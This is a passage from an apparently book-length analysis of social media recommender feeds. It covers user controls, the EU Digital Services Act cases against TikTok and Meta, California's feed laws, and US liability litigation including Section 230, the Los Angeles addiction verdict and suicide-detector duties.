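Newer tools require more input than a tap. Instagram and TikTok let users reset their recommendations and adjust lists of topics. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets people choose among feeds built by other users. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes an experimental video platform where users can adjust sliders for topics and variety and set how many videos each of two algorithms supplies.

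A reset deletes a viewer's old log but doesn't change the habits that produced it. In the earlier example, three batches of videos raised one viewer's share of sad videos from 5 to 15 percent. After a reset to 5 percent, three more batches would raise it to 15 percent again. A topic list could keep the share low for longer, provided the platform gives the list more weight than her viewing time.

Controls also do little if people don't use them or if their choices aren't kept. About a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X had already chosen the chronological feed, but people willing to join a study of feeds may not be typical users. In a case decided by an Amsterdam court in October 2025, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram made the feed without profiling hard to find and switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened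 the app or moved between its sections.

### Measuring the effort of changing a feed

Someone who used to love horror films and has gone off them may have to skip a great many before the recommender registers the change. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, call this effort the "barrier to exit" and propose a way to estimate it from ratings. For each period $t$, they score a user's apparent interest in category $i$ as

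$$c_t^i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} m_{tj}^i \, r_{tj}$$

where $r_{tj}$ is the user's rating of film $j$, $m_{tj}^i$ is how strongly the film belongs to the category, and $n$ is the number of films rated in that period. They then set an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below the user's recent average, and average these across categories. A user has changed preference when her score goes from above the upper threshold at time $t_x$ to below the lower one at time $t_y$. The barrier is the sum of her scores on the way down:

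$$\text{barrier} = \sum_{t_x < \tau < t_y} c_\tau^i$$

Suppose the thresholds for horror are 20 and 5. If a user's monthly scores are 22, 15, 12, 8 and 4, her barrier is 15 + 12 + 8, or 35. If her scores are 22, 18, 17, 15, 13, 11, 9, 7 and 4, her barrier is 90. Rakova and Chowdhury suggest that a platform could show users their barriers and let them adjust the thresholds.

A serious weakness of the measure is that it uses only the user's ratings. Someone who loses interest in horror gradually will have a high barrier even if the recommender responds to every rating immediately. Rakova and Chowdhury could not include what the film site MovieLens had recommended, because those lists were not public. They demonstrated the measure on one user and warned that it doesn't generalise easily across people.

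*An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (Rystrøm, 2023) nevertheless applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The barrier rose over time, even after adjusting for how many books people rated and for differences between users and between categories. But the analysis covers only the 50,626 users, out of about 15 million, who had given more than 20 ratings and whose preferences had changed by this definition. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether Amazon's recommender became harder to redirect or the people who rate many books changed how they rate them.

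An operator can measure the effort more directly, because it knows what it recommended. It can take a test account with an established taste, have it click only on another topic, and count the clicks until the feed changes. Suppose a feed shows topics in proportion to past clicks, and an account has 800 clicks on camping and 200 on cooking. It would need 600 more clicks on cooking to make the two equal. If the feed counted only the last 100 clicks, and these were split in the same proportions, about 38 would be enough. The shorter memory makes it easier to leave an old interest behind, but an afternoon spent looking for a friend's birthday present could then dominate the feed.

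## Meeting the legal duties on recommender systems

An operator that has counted how many clicks it takes to change what a feed recommends should keep the figures, because regulators have begun to ask about this. One of the EU's complaints against TikTok is that tapping "not interested" may not change the feed enough. The complaint is made under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services. The DSA's heaviest duties apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission enforces these duties.

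### Six duties in working order

| Step | Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Assess** | 34 | Look for serious risks from its design, at least once a year and before launching features that could greatly affect those risks |
| **Reduce** | 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks |
| **Disclose** | 27 | Explain the main ranking parameters and how users can change them |
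| **Offer an alternative** | 38 | Provide at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |
| **Undergo an audit** | 37 | Pay an independent auditor to check compliance every year |
| **Share data** | 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers |

Article 27 applies to all but the smallest platforms, and the other five apply only to very large ones.

Article 34 of *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2022) requires platforms to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. A platform should therefore not rely on averages, which can hide severe harm to a few users. The law doesn't define which new features need an assessment before launch. A platform that changes a ranking weight as much as X changed its weight on replies should at least record why it did or didn't assess the risks first.

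Article 35 mentions testing and adapting the recommender as one possible measure. To show that a measure is effective, the platform needs a comparison, such as a holdout group that keeps the old feed.

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, why it suggests certain items. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the explanation must include the parameters' relative importance. This is difficult when a model learns for itself which details of a user's history matter. *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, by the law firm Freshfields, warns that technical documentation of such systems is often hard to understand on its own. A platform can still list the user responses that its model predicts and the weight given to each. It should also state how common each response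 is, or readers will misjudge the weights, as many did when X published the weights it uses.

Profiling means using personal data to work out what someone is like or wants. A feed without it might show the newest posts from accounts the user follows, or whatever is popular in her country. In 2025, an Amsterdam court heard Bits of Freedom's complaint and ordered Meta to make a feed without profiling easy to find and to remember the user's choice. Fabbri describes the case as the first in which a court applied the DSA's rules on the transparency and control of recommenders.

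An unnamed Commission official told Politico that only 0.2 percent of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalisation, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). The rest may prefer the personalised feed, or they may not know about the other one. TikTok could find out which by asking a random group of users to choose between the two when they open the app.

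The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform then publishes its risk assessment and the audit report. Because the platform chooses and pays the auditor, the law limits other business between them.

Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data through a national regulator. They could ask for the results of tests a platform has already run, for instance on how a ranking change affected teenagers. But the article doesn't oblige a platform to run a new experiment for them.

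### What the published reports have been worth

The first risk assessments and audits came out in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed the assessments in March 2025 and complained that they focused on harmful posts by users, contained little about how a feed's design adds to the risk, and gave few figures to show that safeguards worked. The groups are not neutral, since they campaign for stricter rules, but anyone can check the assessments for missing figures.

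Some disclosures under Article 27 were also poor. Fabbri found that the page where Facebook was supposed to explain the main parameters of its notification recommender appeared blank until an update in March 2025.

The Commission has been better placed than either to judge the reports, because it could compare TikTok's assessments with the company's internal data. It concluded that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night. A platform can therefore file an assessment every year and still leave out important measures.

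Outsiders have had trouble making the same comparison. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta gave researchers too little access to data, according to EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds*. So far, the published reports are useful mainly as lists of claims to test. Stronger evidence would include a measured harm, a comparison with and without the safeguard, and separate results for vulnerable groups.

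### Automated decisions about one person

The DSA's duties mostly concern a system as a whole, while Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concerns single decisions about one person. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

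Software alone chooses what appears on almost every page of a feed, but Article 22 of the GDPR seldom applies because one page of videos rarely affects anyone as much as a refused loan, even if the harm from thousands of pages adds up. Suicide alerts are a better test of when the article applies, because the response can range from a helpline link to a police visit.

| Action | Does software decide alone? | Is the effect significant? | Does Article 22 apply? |
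|---|---|---|---|
| **Showing a helpline after a search** | Yes | Hardly | Probably not |
| **Alerting a parent about a teenager's searches** | Yes | It could be | Arguably |
| **Calling the emergency services after a reviewer agrees** | No, if the reviewer really decides | Yes | Probably not |
| **Calling the emergency services automatically** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a reviewer really decides depends on what happens in practice. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the bank that receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a suicide score might count as the decision if reviewers approved nearly every alarm. In the earlier example with the low threshold, reviewers approved only 5,720 of 100,890 alarms, or about 6 percent, which is good evidence that they used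 their own judgement. An operator should keep such figures, along with proof that reviewers have the time and authority to disagree.

Meta's alerts about searches, which now also cover the EU, are harder to classify because software sends them without review. An alert could lead a worried parent to offer help, but it could also reveal something to a parent whom the teenager fears. If Meta relied on the family's enrolment as consent, it would need to show that the teenager's agreement was freely given and explicit.

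Human review doesn't make a detector lawful by itself, because the GDPR also restricts the use of health data, whoever makes the decision. Instagram cited the GDPR as its reason for not sending EU posts to human reviewers, even though Article 22 of the same law is meant to secure human judgement.

When a platform hides or deletes a post for breaking its rules, the DSA text published by the Council of the European Union requires it to tell the writer if it used automation to find the post or decide what to do with it. If the writer complains, qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. The DSA also requires platforms to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life. Suicide is generally not a crime in the EU, so this duty would not normally cover a suicidal person's farewell post.

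### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024 and has dealt with the issues one at a time.

| Date | Issue | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2025** | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| **December 2025** | Transparency of advertising | Closed after TikTok made binding commitments |
| **February 2026** | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach |
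| **July 2026** | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| **November 2026** | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach |

The February finding concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features keep rewarding users with new content and put them on "autopilot". This description resembles the two-system model, in which impulse carries a user from one appealing item to the next. The Commission also thought TikTok's safeguards were weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. It suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

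The Commission accused TikTok of ignoring warning signs, including how often people open the app. That sign is ambiguous, because people can open an app often by deliberate choice or out of compulsive habit. A platform could better tell the two apart by asking some frequent visitors whether they meant to open the app and whether they were glad they did.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports.

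On 6 November, the European Commission turned to what TikTok's feed recommends. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more users interact with one type of content, the more of it they see. The article by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, gives the example of someone who repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss. The algorithm treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more of them. The Commission believes repeated exposure may increase anxiety or sadness, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders.

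It alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm could draw users into such loops, and that its measures against them do not work well enough. In its view, the measures meant to vary the feed still let similar videos appear too often, and the "not interested" button may have too little effect because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want.

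The choice of measure matters for the complaint about variety. To detect a rabbit hole, a platform has to count similar videos over days or weeks. If TikTok never showed two weight-loss videos in a row, the feed would look varied at any moment, but a user who watched 400 videos a day could still see 200 about weight loss.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be the biggest change. In the earlier example of videos A and B, B would always come first because the user is less likely to reject it. But the app would then have no positive sign of interest in either video, so it would need a different signal, such as likes or survey answers.

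Whether the change helped would depend largely on what replaced viewing time. The Commission blames likes as well as viewing, so someone who likes every weight-loss video could still fall into a rabbit hole. A platform could also switch to the chance that a user finishes a video, which measures nearly the same thing as viewing time. The regular tests would have to show that users see fewer harmful videos in a row.

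TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct, intuitive control over their feeds, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

### Where enforcement stands

None of these findings is final. TikTok can examine the Commission's files, reply in writing and offer changes, and the Commission has to consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If it confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. The fine would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. By late November 2026, the Commission had not fined TikTok.

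Meta faces a similar case. On 10 July 2026, the Commission announced its view that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram breaks the DSA (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). This finding is also preliminary, although the headline doesn't say so. It covers personalised recommendations and autoplay, and the investigation is still open, according to *Soziale Medien* in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen.

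Since 2023, the Commission has issued 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies: AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. Critics think the Commission is too slow. It replies that its decisions have to hold up in court and that it would rather improve services than collect fines. It recently closed another case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report.

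The duty to assess risks already applies, so an operator should measure rabbit-hole effects without waiting for a final decision. However, the Commission's list of remedies is not settled law. According to Politico, as cited by Infobae, the November finding was the first to treat engagement-based recommendations as an infringement, so the courts have yet to test the idea.

### Rules in the UK, China and California

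Other governments have started from different ideas of what makes a feed harmful.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main rule for feeds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK Online Safety Act** | Mainly children, as far as feeds are concerned | Keep the most harmful content out of children's recommendations | Child safety duties in force since July 2025 |
| **China's recommendation rules** | All users | Let users turn personalisation off | In force since March 2022 |
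| **California's SB 976** | Under-18s | No personalised feed without a parent's consent | A judge refused to block it in August; appeal pending |
| **California's AB 1709** | Under-16s | No personalised feed or autoplay, even with a parent's consent | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027; under challenge |

The UK's approach depends on classifying content. Its regulator, Ofcom, expects risky services to filter content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and to let children reject recommendations. Companies can use other measures if those are equally effective. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. This approach can protect a child from the first harmful video, before any feedback loop begins, but it relies on software that can distinguish a video promoting self-harm from one about recovery.

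Like the DSA, China's rules let users switch off personalisation. They also let users delete the labels that a service uses to target them. Services that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. The rules forbid addictive designs but also require recommenders to promote "mainstream values", so the same powers that could protect users also help the government control what they read.

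California's two laws regulate the use of personal data to select posts, whatever the posts are about. Infobae's *California prohibirá desde 2027 los feeds personalizados y la reproducción automática* (2026) reports that AB 1709 covers feeds that rank posts using a user's history, profile or other persistent information. It doesn't cover private messages or searches that aren't permanently linked to the person. Teenagers under 16 can keep their accounts without these features. The penalty is up to $25,000 per child for a negligent violation and $50,000 for an intentional one. A platform that negligently gave personalised feeds to 100,000 children could owe up to $2.5 billion. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law.

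A third California law requires apps with personalised feeds to show a health warning, also from January 2027. Minors will see it for at least ten seconds when they first open the app each day, unless they close it, and for 30 seconds after three hours of use, according to El Cronista's *Social media apps will have to show teens this warning*. By then they may welcome a break, but they may also have learned to ignore such screens.

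### Free expression and the California lawsuits

Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over AB 1709 on 4 November 2026, in three separate federal cases. They argue that the law violates their First Amendment right to free speech, because choosing and ordering posts is an editorial judgement. They also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post.

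Federal judge Edward Davila had rejected a similar free-speech argument in August, when he refused to block SB 976. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, Davila accepted that a platform expresses a value when it bans self-harm content. But he reasoned that it shows cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because anyone at the company thinks cats are good. He called the personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests. EPIC, a privacy group that submitted its views to Davila's court, argues in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the new lawsuits mostly repeat arguments he rejected.

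People choose a recommender's ranking weights, and its log of user behavior partly reflects what it showed earlier, so it does not simply mirror what users want. This gives some support to the companies' claim that they make choices about content. However, a weight chosen to keep people scrolling does not clearly express a message, and courts will have to decide how much protection such a choice deserves as speech.

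TikTok makes a more practical objection, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). A mother might check the app, set a 30-minute daily limit and decide that a personalised feed would introduce her 15-year-old to good science videos. Under the new law she could no longer allow that feed, whereas SB 976 leaves the decision to her. But the teenagers most at risk may not have a parent who checks the app.

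Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued before the law passed that its broad terms would amount to banning teenagers from social media. The law also affects adults' privacy, because a platform can't withhold a feature from under-16s without estimating everyone's age. California has tried to limit the effect on privacy by having phones and computers send apps one of four age bands instead of a date of birth. This reveals less about each user, but the age band is accurate only if someone enters the right age when setting up the device.

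Atkins (2026) reports in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* that California's lawyers told a federal judge on 3 December that the state would not voluntarily delay enforcing SB 976. They argued that the companies had waited too long to sue. Unless a court intervenes, platforms must comply from 1 January. The appeals court will probably hear arguments about the law in the spring, so platforms may have to build feeds to comply with a law that a court later strikes down.

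### Whether the evidence is strong enough

The companies can fairly object that nobody has shown how much a personalised feed harms the average teenager. The large experiments on feeds enrolled adults and found small effects or none. The audits that tested whether feeds show people more and more harmful content used scripted accounts rather than real users. The Commission says it drew on TikTok's internal data, research on addiction and interviews with experts, but it has published only summaries of its findings, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is.

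Article 34 of the DSA covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so it does not require proof of harm to the average user. A platform can foresee that a feed that responds to viewing time will show more weight-loss videos to someone with an eating disorder who can't stop watching them. That is a good reason to make the platform test its feed and offer controls. A ban on personalisation for all teenagers under 16 needs stronger evidence, because it also takes personalised feeds away from those who benefit from them.

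Some of that evidence may soon come from California. If AB 1709 takes effect, 15-year-olds will lose their personalised feeds, but 16-year-olds can keep theirs with a parent's consent. Researchers could compare the sleep, mood and time spent on the apps of teenagers just below and just above the age limit, before and after January. The comparison would understate the law's effect if many 15-year-olds gave a false age, so researchers would also need to check which feed each teenager had.

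## Establishing who answers for harm

A regulator can fine a platform for failing to assess its risks, but a family that sues over an injury has to persuade a court that the company is responsible for it. Suppose a 14-year-old girl develops an eating disorder after months of weight-loss videos. Nobody at the company chose those videos for her. One team designed the model, another set the weight on viewing time, a third added autoplay, and strangers made the videos. The girl's viewing then led the recommender to show her more of them.

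### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person can predict and control what it does. The makers of a learning machine can't fully do either, because its behaviour depends on data it receives later. So blaming them would be unfair, and there may be nobody else to blame. In the girl's case, each team could truthfully say that it hadn't chosen or foreseen the videos she saw.

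A company that rewards its system for viewing time can expect some users to get more and more of what they can't stop watching, and it can test for this, even if it doesn't foresee any particular video. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case about a mass shooting in New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, the dissenting judges argued similarly that social media companies alone control their platforms, earn their revenue by maximising engagement, and are best placed to know about the harm and prevent it.

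The dissenters wanted to apply strict products liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if nobody was careless. Someone hurt by a badly made ladder doesn't have to find the worker who made the mistake. Strict liability handles compensation better than blame, since a company can owe money even if none of its engineers did anything wrong. The girl's own viewing doesn't excuse the company, because the company chose to treat viewing as a request for more.

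### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own act

In the US, such a family first has to get past Section 230, the 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it after a New York court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's defamatory statements because the company screened some content. Under the law, someone defamed in a post can sue its author but not the platform.

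Section 230 doesn't mention recommendations, and courts disagree about whether they are part of publishing. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a child who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court had described selecting and arranging other people's posts as expressive activity.

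The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A white supremacist had murdered the plaintiff's father at a church in Charleston, and she argued that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the killer. The court compared the algorithm to newspaper editors choosing what goes on the front page, which is a normal part of publishing.

*Patterson* arose from the 2022 murder of ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. In July 2025, the Fourth Department followed *M.P.* and dismissed the claims against the social media companies. It objected that, under *Anderson*, platforms would be liable for every defamatory post they recommend. It added that if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment protects it anyway. The court called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour. *Anderson* did not address the First Amendment argument,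 because TikTok had not raised it.

New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of the Buffalo mass shooting claims against social media companies by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, but on different grounds. The majority held that the killer's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", according to The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*. Judge Jenny Rivera, dissenting, would have let juries decide whether the frequency of mass shootings had put the companies on notice. The court did not decide the Section 230 question for Meta, Google, Snap and Reddit, according to WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026). The majority's reasoning gives a platform less protection when the injured person is the user and no third party committed a crime.

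Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a brief to that court, argued for a middle position that would protect recommendations unless the platform contributes to the illegality by more than amplifying speech. Platforms would keep their protection for decisions inseparable from publishing but could be liable for other design or engineering decisions that cause harm.

### Algorithms that only follow behaviour

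In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly did not consider feeds that respond "solely to how users act online" and apply no independent content standards. This leaves three ways to treat a recommendation.

| What the court takes the recommendation to be | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing other people's posts** | Protects the platform | The court need not decide |
| **The platform's own expression** | Does not protect it | Probably protects it |
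| **An automatic response to behaviour** | Courts could still call it publishing | *Moody* left the question open |

A family that shows an algorithm expresses nothing must therefore still persuade the court that its claim is not about publishing.

It is unclear which real feeds belong in the last row. The Fourth Department thought the platforms' feeds in *Patterson* did not belong there, because the plaintiffs had accused the platforms of choosing material to maximise engagement. But a feed that maximises engagement may have no other standard for content, which is close to what the Supreme Court described. When Judge Davila refused to block California's SB 976 in August, he treated a personalised feed as reflecting its user's interests.

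The companies' best arguments also conflict. To claim First Amendment protection, a company has to say that its people decide what the feed should promote. That makes it harder for the company to tell a jury that nobody chose what the girl saw.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Many families now sue over a platform's design instead of its content. In the first such personal injury case to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that her lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The judge let the case go to trial, reasoning that it concerned product design rather than speech.

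On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google, which owns YouTube, was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta and Google have since appealed.

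The verdict matters mainly because about 3,300 similar cases are pending in California's state courts. Kaley's case was a "bellwether", a test case that lawyers on both sides use to estimate what the others are worth. If every plaintiff won $6 million, the total would be about $20 billion. That is only a rough guide, because the verdict doesn't bind other juries and many plaintiffs may have weaker evidence.

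No second bellwether case has produced a verdict. One plaintiff settled with three companies and dropped his claims against Meta before a trial planned for July, and another dropped her remaining claims in August after settling with TikTok. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that a trial for two teenagers began in late October, but Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. A school district in rural Kentucky, the first district due to go to trial, had already settled with all four companies for $27 million. Settlements pay the plaintiffs sooner but leave other families without a ruling to rely on.

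The companies have also failed to get an early ruling on Section 230 in the federal cases, of which more than 3,100 were pending in August. On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeals as premature, holding that Section 230 can protect a company from liability but not from the lawsuit itself (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). The companies can therefore raise the issue on appeal only after a final judgment. The Fourth Department had taken nearly the opposite view in *Patterson*, where it called early dismissal essential because a long lawsuit would itself defeat the law's purpose.

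### The states' cases against Meta

On 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. On 6 August, a judge in the same case found that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community, and ordered it to pay another $567 million and introduce safety measures for young people. Meta said it would appeal. In October, New Mexico won a separate case, with penalties of $25 billion, over Meta's statements about data privacy, not its recommendations.

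The largest trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to minors and of misleading the public about the risks. Together with 25 other states, they also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta's lawyer replied that the states had quoted its internal studies out of context and that the company had worked to reduce the risks, according to Michigan Public's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). Meta said the four states were seeking up to $1.4 trillion in penalties, while the states suggested a figure closer to $200 billion.

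The trial ended after little more than a week. *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement over social media harms to children* reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $16.68 billion and denied wrongdoing. Later reports put its settlements with nearly all the states at up to $18 billion over ten years, $5 billion of which depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar deals. Spread evenly, that is $1.8 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. New Mexico and Florida did not join. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers still had to approve the agreement and said she probably would, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026).

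Meta also agreed to set a hard limit on teenagers' daily use, block use at night, and stop push notifications during school hours. Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026) also lists stronger age checks, controls on harmful content and limits on "like" counts. News reports of the deal mention no change to what the recommender maximises, so teenagers could still spend their permitted time on a feed that is hard to stop scrolling.

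### Are design claims really about content?

In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the plaintiffs have merely relabeled claims about content as claims about design. He says nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even if it had the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing "illusory" because a platform's design consists of decisions about how to present other people's posts.

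The example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but design may contribute too. Suppose a girl watches for the following number of minutes each night:

| | Without autoplay | With autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| **Paint drying** | 0 | 0 |
| **Videos she enjoys** | 60 | 150 |

Masnick compares the two rows, whereas the plaintiffs' claim depends on the bottom one, where autoplay adds 90 minutes with the same videos.

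But Section 230 protects publishing decisions even when they cause harm. The dissenters in *Patterson* therefore asked whether a company could fix the fault without reviewing, editing or removing anyone's posts. It could stop sending notifications at night, for example, or offer better parental controls. The clearest precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Snap had made the filter itself, and the danger did not depend on what any message contained, so Section 230 did not apply.

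The test works less well for recommendations. To show a girl fewer weight-loss videos, the company has to show her other posts instead, which looks much more like an editor's decision. Even the dissenters accepted that autoplay and endless feeds "at least tangentially" involve other people's content. The federal court in Oakland has similarly barred claims about some features and allowed claims about others. Masnick's objection is therefore strongest against claims about ranking and weakest against claims about notifications.

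He also worries about small websites, since even a forum that puts the newest posts first has made a design choice. A small forum might well win a lawsuit over that choice but be unable to afford the trial, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling makes it harder to get the case dismissed early.

### Is the science of addiction strong enough?

Meta has argued that it could not have misled anyone about whether its apps are addictive, because "social media addiction" is not a recognised psychiatric diagnosis. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who says researchers disagree about whether compulsive use is an addiction. Some say it has enough of the features of addiction, including loss of control and continued use despite harm, to count as one. Others find the evidence of dependency weak, partly because studies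 rely on users' own reports. Nesi thinks addiction may be the right word for a small number of people but not for the vast majority.

Even a proven effect on average might not win an individual case. Suppose 15 percent of heavy users and 10 percent of comparable light users become depressed, and that heavy use causes the whole difference. The calculation is the same as for the share of purchases that a recommendation causes:

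$$\text{share of cases caused by heavy use} = \frac{15\% - 10\%}{15\%} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Two-thirds of the depressed heavy users would have become depressed anyway. A plaintiff with only these averages could not show that heavy use probably caused her own depression. She would need evidence about herself, such as when her symptoms began and whether they eased when she stopped using the app.

The plaintiffs can answer that a jury judges one person's case and doesn't have to decide what social media does to the average teenager. In Los Angeles, the jury had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's harm, not that it was the only cause. Nesi's narrower use of "addiction" is compatible with such a claim, and she argues that using the word precisely strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. The plaintiffs also rely on internal documents. According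 to The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026), these showed that companies knew about addiction risks. Such documents can help prove that a company was negligent or misled the public, but they don't show how much harm it caused.

The scientific objection matters less in some of the states' cases. A state that accuses a company of hiding what it knew has to prove what the company knew and what it told the public, but may not need to prove that the app caused a particular child's illness.

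### When a detector misses someone or sends police wrongly

Suicide alerts raise different legal questions, because the score and the decision to call the police are plainly the company's own. Section 230 also protects a company that restricts access to objectionable material in good faith, but calling the police does not restrict access to anything. There is little case law on platforms' suicide detectors, so the likely answers must be inferred from rules courts developed for other situations.

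US law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger. Federal privacy law lets a provider give a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone's life is in danger, but doesn't require it to. A duty can still arise if someone has a special relationship with the person at risk, or starts to help and does so carelessly. In the second case, whoever sues usually has to show that the attempt increased the danger or that someone relied on it. For example, a friend might not have called for help because Facebook said it had already done so.

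*Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) shows how Section 230 might limit such claims. A woman sued Yahoo for not removing fake profiles of her after an employee promised it would. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claim that Yahoo had carried out the task negligently, because removing profiles is a publisher's job, but allowed a claim based on the broken promise. By that reasoning, a family would probably fail by arguing that a platform should have deleted a post. It would have a better chance if the platform had promised to alert someone and then didn't. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users only that it "may" notify their trusted contact, so it would be hard to show that it made a firm promise.

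Liability could also depend on what the company knew. In *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018), Massachusetts' highest court held that a university must take reasonable steps if it actually knows that a student has attempted suicide or stated a plan to do so. MIT had no such knowledge and was not liable. Courts may not extend this rule to platforms, which have a looser relationship with their users than a university has with its students. If they did, a high score from software would probably be weaker evidence of knowledge than a reviewer's written conclusion that someone was in danger. Platforms successfully argued that the Buffalo shooting was unforeseeable, but a company whose own detector had flagged a post would struggle to argue the same about the writer's death.

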